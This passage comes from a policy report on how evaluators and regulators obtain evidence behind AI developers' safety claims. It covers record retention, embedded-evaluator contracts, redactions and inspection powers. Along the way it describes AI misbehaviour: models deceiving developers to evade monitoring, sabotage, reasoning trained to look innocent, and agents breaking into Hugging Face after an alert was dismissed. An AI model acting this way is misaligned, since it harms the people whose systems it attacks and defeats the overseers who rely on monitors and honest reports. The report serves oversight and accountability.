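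The texts also don't mention keeping intermediate checkpoints. A developer could comply with every retention period in the table and still leave a reviewer unable to test whether a tendency to subvert oversight grew during training. Logs of reward changes are only slightly better protected. The EU chapter calls for a high-level description of the training method, and a change to a grader might count as a "key decision", but only if it was part of the company's risk assessment.

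Which alerts and incidents get recorded depends on how serious they were. The EU chapter covers serious incidents and related near misses. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident more narrowly. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Alerts that employees closed as false alarms would usually fall outside all of these definitions, but a reviewer would need them to find out whether any were real.

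Decision records may be written too late. The EU chapter tells developers to "keep track of" key decisions but lets them wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it. An honest explanation written months after a decision can still leave out what the company knew at the time, especially if the decision turned out badly.

The penalties don't make up for these gaps. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation if the developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Failing to retain a record is not on the list. An earlier version of the Illinois bill had almost the same list, plus failure to commission an audit. But if a developer wrote a retention schedule into its published framework, breaking the schedule would presumably count as breaking the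 framework. This may be the easiest way to make record-keeping enforceable under current law.

### What keeping records costs

Storage cost is a poor reason to delete text. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 100 kilobytes each, they would occupy about 48 terabytes. At a common cloud price of $23 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1,100 a month. Checkpoints are much larger. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training can multiply that several times. Keeping a thousand such checkpoints would cost at least $46,000 a month, so a developer could reasonably keep a selection, such as those from before and after each major change in training.

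The risk of theft is a stronger reason to store fewer checkpoints, because each one is another copy of the weights to protect. Offline storage with few keyholders reduces this risk but makes the material slower to retrieve. A company can also keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for each checkpoint it deletes. A reviewer could use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches the deleted checkpoint, but could not use it to test the model if no copy survives.

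Legal exposure also discourages record-keeping. An email in which an engineer doubts a safety test could help a plaintiff years later, so company lawyers often prefer short retention periods and careful wording. To reassure developers, the EU chapter states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may help with the AI Office, but a voluntary European code gives little protection in an American lawsuit.

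A duty to keep whatever staff write can encourage them to write less. They may move a difficult discussion from email to a phone call, or leave the reasons out of a memo. Rules that only forbid deletion don't prevent this. A better rule would require the company to create certain records, such as a dated memo for each release with the objections and the responses to them.

Developers also have a selfish reason to write things down. New York's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company with the March transcripts and memo would find this much easier to show than one with neither.

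### Legal holds and internal audit

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party reasonably expects litigation. Lawyers identify the relevant people and systems, tell staff what to keep and have engineers switch off automatic deletion. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

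Courts can also directly order a party to preserve records. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The order shows that a developer can suspend deletion on a large scale, but that doing so affects people outside the dispute.

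An ordinary legal hold would probably come too late for a safety reviewer, because it usually starts when a company expects a lawsuit. Nobody expects one in the March example, so a 90-day deletion schedule would have removed the March logs by the end of June. The developer would need to start a similar hold on the day it makes the claim and keep it until the review ends. The hold would still preserve only what the developer had recorded.

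Someone also has to check that the hold works. Internal audit is a natural candidate because it reports to the board rather than to the teams that build and release models. Companies design it to have unrestricted access to internal information, and its staff already work within the company's security systems. Under the EU chapter, developers should make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues include logging, monitoring and incident response among the things internal auditors could test.

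If internal audit runs the archive, it cannot independently judge whether the records are complete. It would be safer for a security team to run the storage while internal audit maintains the list of required records and approves any deletion during a hold. Outsiders may still doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Partly for this reason, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists.

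Annual audits are the usual standard for high-risk areas in other industries, but they would be too infrequent to catch a log soon after it stopped recording. Gomez and colleagues describe two faster options. Rapid reviews give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing uses automated checks to find problems almost as they occur. Continuous auditing is expensive to set up, but an automatic warning when expected records stopped arriving might have revealed the eleven-month gap in the coverage of Anthropic's safety classifier much sooner.

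Auditors should test the archive itself as well as the policy that governs it. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. To test a safety archive, auditors could pick a claim from six months earlier, ask without warning for every record behind it, and see what the company can produce.

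## Agreeing access, secrecy and publication terms

A developer with a complete archive can still decide who reads it. Most outside reviewers in 2025 and 2026 had no legal right to see internal evidence, so a contract set which systems and staff they could reach, how long they had, and what they could publish.

### From short tests to unredacted documents

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got only a brief test of a nearly finished model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), AI companies reported the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. Answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks".

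Contracts for such tests could give the company final say over what reviewers publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's own contracts. A reviewer had to submit any publication to OpenAI and wait for written approval. One clause made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything the reviewer discovered by using them. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential. A reviewer bound by both clauses who caught an unreleased model sabotaging a task would have needed permission to report it, and also to explain that the contract was why the report left it out.

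OpenAI says it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular all published reports after such a check. That is a decent record, but readers cannot tell what the drafts contained or whether other reports went unpublished.

METR got better terms from Anthropic in August 2025, when it reviewed a safety case arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft with and without its proposed redactions, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, and unredacted samples from its alignment tests. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

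METR judged them on four criteria:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR accepted the company's two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. METR found that two of the removed items mattered to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had shared the estimate and some of the details with METR. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold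 the contents of both from the public.

The right to ask further questions was at least as useful as the documents. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its safety case. A reviewer who had only the document would probably have repeated the mistake.

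METR's non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR had an informal understanding that the review was to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. This understanding was never tested by a serious disagreement, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It might not have held if METR had found that the model was dangerous.

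Later reviews followed the same pattern. METR (2026) applied the four criteria again to the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 extended this kind of work from one company to four, but only Anthropic let a METR employee work inside the company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) warns against reading the resulting criticisms as a sign that Anthropic is unusually vulnerable, since it was the first to allow this kind of scrutiny. When access is voluntary, the most open company can end up with the worst press. The same source notes that METR doesn't say whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can't be sure which models the conclusions cover. METR planned to repeat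 the exercise later in the year with any willing company.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would have access much like an employee's and would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

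The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, responded on 18 September with an open letter from more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
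3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. The company cannot retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of work and would benefit from the conditions. That is a reason to read the letter partly as an opening negotiating position, although its conditions would also constrain the evaluators.

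The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. METR's Frontier Risk Report was one of its early uses. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A shared format makes it easier to notice when one reviewer had a right that another lacked.

Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

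### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company equipment and workspace.

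The publication terms were also closer to the pledge than the October talks had suggested. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

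OpenAI's November agreements included Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo Research and METR. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

The OpenAI column below uses the terms that Transluce and Apollo disclosed.

| Issue | September statements | Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI pilots |
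|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Employee-like access | Access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for third-party data | Roughly the tools and systems of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, tests and records |
| Staff | Anthropic: evaluators can speak directly to employees | Candid one-to-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
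| Publication | "Without editorial control" (Amodei); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Public release of findings and evidence | No company veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI: developers may request redactions | Time-limited process, only for listed interests such as security and privacy | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may comment | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information; Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
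| Payment | Anthropic: no settled funding system | Never contingent on findings; no other significant business with the company | None | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

The OpenAI pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but considered the promise unmet, and noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Evaluators had to compromise. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires employee-equivalent access, but seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access".

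OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Scope, systems and staff

Reviewers want to follow the evidence wherever it leads, while a company wants a defined job that it can staff and secure. If the scope is too narrow, an accurate report can answer a question that hardly matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

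*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine whole safety cases, including whether staff followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. The first pilots are narrower, and Transluce will see only select alignment tests, plus a large number of transcripts and some safety case documents. If those tests happen to be OpenAI's best, the review will overstate the quality of its other tests.

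Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Access to employees is a separate point of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but an employee with information that could embarrass the company may not want the company to arrange the meeting. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

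The company may also have a say in who does the reviewing. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who enters, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, but they could also be used to keep out a persistent critic, so it would help if reviewers published the number of rejections and the grounds given.

### Time and compute

Short reviews take less of the company's staff time and are easier to fit around a release, but reviewers need enough time to learn unfamiliar systems, test an idea and check the answer. Transluce has six weeks from early December, compared with Apollo's four months.

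METR's assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, finished at the company in October, gives a better sense of the work involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. That is about six person-months on one question, compared with the four that Barrett and colleagues spent reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from outside.

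A limit on compute weakens any finding that a model did nothing wrong. Suppose a model attempts sabotage once in every 1,000 trials. A reviewer who can run only 500 trials has a 61% chance of seeing no attempts, while one who can run 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. The contract should therefore give reviewers enough compute to detect the rarest behaviour they need to rule out, or the report should state the lowest rate they could have detected with the compute they had.

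OpenAI's principles, as Constantin describes them, give developers time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers accept similar delays so that attackers cannot use a flaw before its owner repairs it. The delay needs a fixed limit because, with about 110 days between major releases, even a 90-day hold could postpone a warning until the company was about to replace the model.

### Leaks to rivals

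Developers worry most that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Few organisations can do this work, and METR has dealt with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in a single year. Even an honest evaluator who has read one company's training method cannot forget it when evaluating another company, and might later take a job there.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that gives an evaluator its most valuable files has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its discretion.

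One person told Reuters that the safeguards under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer learns which problems the reviewer is pursuing, and staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague. Restricting individual evaluators to one company at a time seems tolerable if their organisation can hire enough people. Applying the same rule to whole organisations would have ruled out the four-company comparison in the Frontier Risk Report.

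Company laptops and on-site work do less damage to the findings because they restrict how data leaves, not what reviewers can read. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period of a few months before an evaluator can join a rival would address the fear of poaching fairly directly.

None of this settles what the reviewer can publish. Another person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. A training method may be a trade secret and also the reason a model learned to hide its reasoning. A computing budget may reveal both the company's strategy and how much more capable the next model is likely to be. A clause that protects all intellectual property can therefore exclude the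 most important evidence, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Redaction

Anthropic's 2026 reports show how much a redaction can change. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

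The public sentence made an uncertain estimate sound like a clear result below a threshold, though it was not false. Readers learned this because METR could see the original and comment on the difference.

The same right helped less in November, when METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its narrow redaction categories, so those categories may not have applied. But even narrow categories could cover most of the evidence on a question like this, because the best evidence about the speed of a company's research is likely to be commercially valuable.

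Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Replying for the company on 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused because the missing material could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic could object that a committee might leak the report, but it did not do so in its letter.

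OpenAI's terms for Transluce restrict publication more broadly than a list of protected topics would. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. If Transluce found deception in 2% of trials with the released models and 20% with the internal one, its public report could give only the 2% figure. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see the 20% figure.

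OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", a phrase that covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to examine. Apollo Research's terms at least rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can disclose when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. This right is a clear advance on the terms in the 2025 contract excerpts, which kept the agreement itself secret.

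A good redaction clause would list the categories of information that may be redacted, set a deadline, require each redaction to be visibly marked, and let the reviewer summarise what is missing. METR's 2025 review marked its redactions and summarised them. Where a number is too sensitive to publish, a range or a sentence such as "the redacted figure supports the company's claim" may preserve most of its value to readers.

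### Payment and conflicts of interest

Reviewers disagree about taking developers' money. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee because it thinks evaluation should grow into a normal industry. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment that never depends on results, and some decline it.

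A fixed fee can still influence a reviewer who hopes for another contract. Refusing fees removes that pressure, but the reviewer then needs other funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which few evaluators could match. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the October assessment. Free use matters less than cash, but an evaluator that came to depend on it would be easier to pressure.

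Wider business ties are harder to manage than fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. The Forum's letter would bar evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess. Whether Accenture could meet that condition depends on its other dealings with Anthropic, which it should disclose in any report it writes.

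Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check in the way it might count METR's. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

### Retaliation and disputes

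A company can punish an evaluator without suing it, by no longer answering its questions, rejecting its next request for access, or choosing a more agreeable reviewer next time. Evaluators know this while they are writing, and they may soften a word or leave out a paragraph in ways no reader could detect.

The Forum wants protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies will want to keep the right to sue over real leaks, so a workable clause would protect good-faith findings and reasonable choices of method, but not the disclosure of secrets. It would also help to set a minimum term and bar the company from ending the review early because of the findings.

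The terms Transluce published list no such protection, but they set out a route for disputes. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee is independent of management but part of OpenAI's governance. If it sides with the company, Transluce can publish that OpenAI refused, but it cannot make OpenAI hand over the evidence.

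## Using legal powers when a developer refuses

A statute can let a reviewer obtain evidence that a company has decided to withhold, which Transluce's contract does not. Regulators in older industries obtain such evidence in six main ways. A hypothetical case helps show how they differ. A developer claims that its models have never attempted sabotage during internal use, but refuses to show anyone the alerts its monitors raised in July.

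- With a power of entry, an inspector can go to the developer's office and look at the monitoring system.
- With a document demand, a regulator lists the July alerts in a written notice and sets a deadline.
- With a power to compel answers, an inspector can ask the engineer who closed an alert why they closed it.
- With a commissioned report, a regulator has an outside expert test the monitors, and the developer has to cooperate.
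- A permanent on-site inspector might have seen the alerts in July.
- Under a licence condition, the developer may not run the model until it has produced the evidence that the licence requires.

A licence requirement makes delay a problem for the developer, which has to wait until the regulator is satisfied. When a regulator relies on document demands instead, the model stays in use while the regulator tries to get the evidence.

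### Inspectors in factories and nuclear plants

Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, British safety inspectors can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, without suspecting an offence, if they have reason to believe this is necessary to enforce safety law. If they think the situation may be dangerous, they can enter at any time. They can order the company to leave things undisturbed, take photographs and samples, and test or remove items that seem dangerous. They can also demand documents and require anyone likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true.

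The employee being questioned may choose one person to be present, and the inspector decides who else may attend, so the company's lawyer has no automatic right to be there. Apollo Research has much less freedom than the inspector to question staff at OpenAI.

The 1974 powers suit machinery better than software. An inspector can test an "article or substance", and it is unclear whether a trained model is either. The *Energy Act 2013*, which covers nuclear inspectors, is closer to what an AI reviewer would need. It defines a document as information recorded in any form, and inspectors can check the operation of any computer used in connection with a relevant document. With a similar power, an AI inspector could plant a suspicious transcript and watch the monitor process it, instead of relying on a printout of the monitor's settings. Nuclear inspectors can also bring anyone their agency approves,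 such as an outside specialist. Preventing someone from answering an inspector's questions is an offence, which would cover a manager who orders an engineer not to talk.

Inspectors can also act on what they find by issuing notices under the *Energy Act 2013*. An improvement notice requires a company to remedy a breach of the law or of its site licence by a deadline. A prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, immediately if necessary. The company can appeal against either to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

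These powers are backed by a licence that anyone operating a nuclear reactor in Britain must hold. Its standard conditions require the operator to have arrangements for producing safety cases and to give the regulator copies on request. Developers don't need an equivalent licence to train or run a frontier model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations require each plant to give inspectors rent-free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Nuclear plants have been legally required for decades to give the kind of "employee-like access" that AI companies promised in September 2026. To keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with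 the people they inspect, the Commission has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years.

### Financial regulators and commissioned experts

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), get their powers to demand evidence from *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2022), part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 165 lets either regulator demand any information or documents it reasonably requires for its work and make the firm verify them. An officer with written authorisation can require the firm to hand them over without delay. The power also covers formerly authorised firms and other companies in a firm's group, so a firm can't avoid a demand by giving up its authorisation or moving the files to a sister company.

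Officials may not understand what they receive, a problem any AI regulator would have. Section 166 deals with this by letting the regulator appoint a "skilled person" to report on a matter, or make the firm appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm, and anyone who has provided it with relevant services, must give this expert all the help they reasonably need, and a court can enforce this duty by injunction. When the regulator makes the appointment, its rules can require the firm to pay.

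Having the regulator appoint the reviewer is probably the most useful model for safety cases. A regulator could appoint METR or Apollo to examine a developer's monitors, and a court order would be available if staff did not cooperate. The evaluator would depend less on the developer's goodwill, because the regulator would decide whether to appoint it again. This model doesn't suit every inquiry. The FCA's *Reports by skilled persons (section 166)*, guidance that applied in 2024, distinguished skilled person reviews from inquiries that mainly gather historic evidence for possible enforcement, for which the FCA has separate investigation powers.

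A neighbouring provision, section 166A, covers firms that have failed to collect or update information as the rules require. The regulator can have a skilled person do it instead, and people can hand over the information despite contractual promises of secrecy if the regulator approved the request beforehand. An equivalent rule for AI could override the non-disclosure agreements of data suppliers, cloud providers and outside testers.

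American bank examiners rely more on routine examinations. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks at least once a year, or every 18 months for many smaller, healthy ones. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round.

Even this much access doesn't guarantee that anyone acts in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and that, when they did identify weaknesses, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

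| Regime | Trigger | Penalty for refusal | Protection of secrets | Self-incrimination and legal privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK workplace inspectors | Need to enforce safety law | Criminal conviction | Legal limits on what inspectors disclose, including trade secrets | Witnesses must answer, but nobody can use the answers as evidence against them; privileged documents are exempt |
| UK nuclear inspectors | Need to enforce nuclear safety or security law | Up to 2 years in prison | Legal limits on disclosure | Same as for workplace inspectors |
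| US resident nuclear inspectors | None; inspectors are always on site | Fines, orders or loss of the licence | Officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime | Individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves, but companies cannot; privilege remains |
| UK financial regulators | Information reasonably required for the regulator's work | Treatment as contempt of court | Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information is a crime | Prosecutors generally cannot use statements compelled by an investigator against the speaker; privileged documents are exempt |
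| US bank examiners | Regular examination | Fines; up to 5 years in prison for corrupt obstruction | Examination reports are confidential | Individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves; banks can share privileged documents without losing privilege against others |

In some cases, British law punishes dishonesty more harshly than silence. Under *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a financial regulator materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. The same penalty applies to anyone who destroys relevant documents when they know or suspect that an investigation is likely, unless they show they did not intend to conceal anything. A routine 90-day deletion schedule would rarely be an offence, so a regulator still depends on separate record-keeping duties.

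### Compelled answers and lawyers' documents

An engineer at a British nuclear site who ignored an alarm has to admit it if an inspector asks, but a prosecutor can't use that answer against them. Section 174 of *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* gives people questioned by financial investigators similar protection in most criminal cases. Requiring answers but limiting their use in court makes sense for safety work, where finding out what went wrong is often more urgent than convicting the person who did it. Under the 1974 and 2013 Acts, the protection covers the speaker and their spouse or civil partner but not the employer, so a company may still have reason to discourage frank answers.

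In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them. Companies have no such right and must produce their records. An investigator might therefore get a ticket showing that an engineer closed an alert, but not the engineer's explanation.

Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle for a document reviewer. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so monitoring logs don't become privileged because a lawyer has read them. But after a serious incident, a company's lawyers often commission the most thorough analysis, and that analysis may be privileged. A regulator should therefore demand the raw logs and have its own expert repeat the analysis.

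Some American companies have a good reason to withhold documents even from a regulator they trust. If a company voluntarily shows a privileged document to an agency, it usually loses the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question, including the one covering California, have refused to let a company waive privilege for the government alone. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their federal regulators without losing the privilege against others. English courts accept similar limited waivers. A comparable rule for AI developers would do the public little harm and would remove one of the better reasons for withholding an incident report.

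### The EU's powers over AI models

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act contain the broadest powers in force specifically for frontier models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must maintain and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give the purpose, legal basis and deadline for each request.

Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an external interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, much as the British financial regulators do. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce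 a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses to provide documents or access, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets. In competition cases, the EU's courts have let companies refuse to answer questions that would force them to admit an infringement, but have not treated advice from in-house lawyers as privileged. If the courts apply the same rules here, a developer could not claim privilege to withhold a memo written by its own legal department.

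These powers have two gaps that matter for safety cases. The articles include no right to enter offices or compel employees to answer questions, so the Commission would normally see only what the company chose to put in its reply. The powers also cover only models placed on the EU market. A model that a developer uses just for its own research may fall outside them, which would leave the claim about internal use largely untested. The Commission could enforce the powers only from 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

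### Subpoenas and audits in the United States

American authorities have mostly acted after something went wrong. In August 2026, the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry.

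An agency doesn't have to wait for harm before issuing a subpoena. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency can investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it could in principle investigate whether a published safety claim matches the company's internal evidence. That is close to a safety case review, although the FTC would be judging whether the company misled its customers, not whether the model was safe enough to use. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

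An earlier inspection power might have helped in the months around the break-in. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July. No American regulator had a standing right to inspect the June alert. Goyal and colleagues report that even the break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The only outside investigation was voluntary and lasted six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

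A resident inspector could have asked on 28 June why the test was still running. The inspector might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff, who had the alert. But an inspector with no responsibility for finishing the evaluation would have had less reason to let it continue.

From 2028, annual audits in Illinois will give outsiders a right to inspect developers before anything goes wrong. The auditor checks compliance, so a developer could pass by following a weak safety framework. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for outside auditors, but its commitments are voluntary. If a developer refuses access to an auditor hired under the Accord, the auditor can resign or complain but cannot use the Accord to get a court order.

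### The proposed FRONTIER Act

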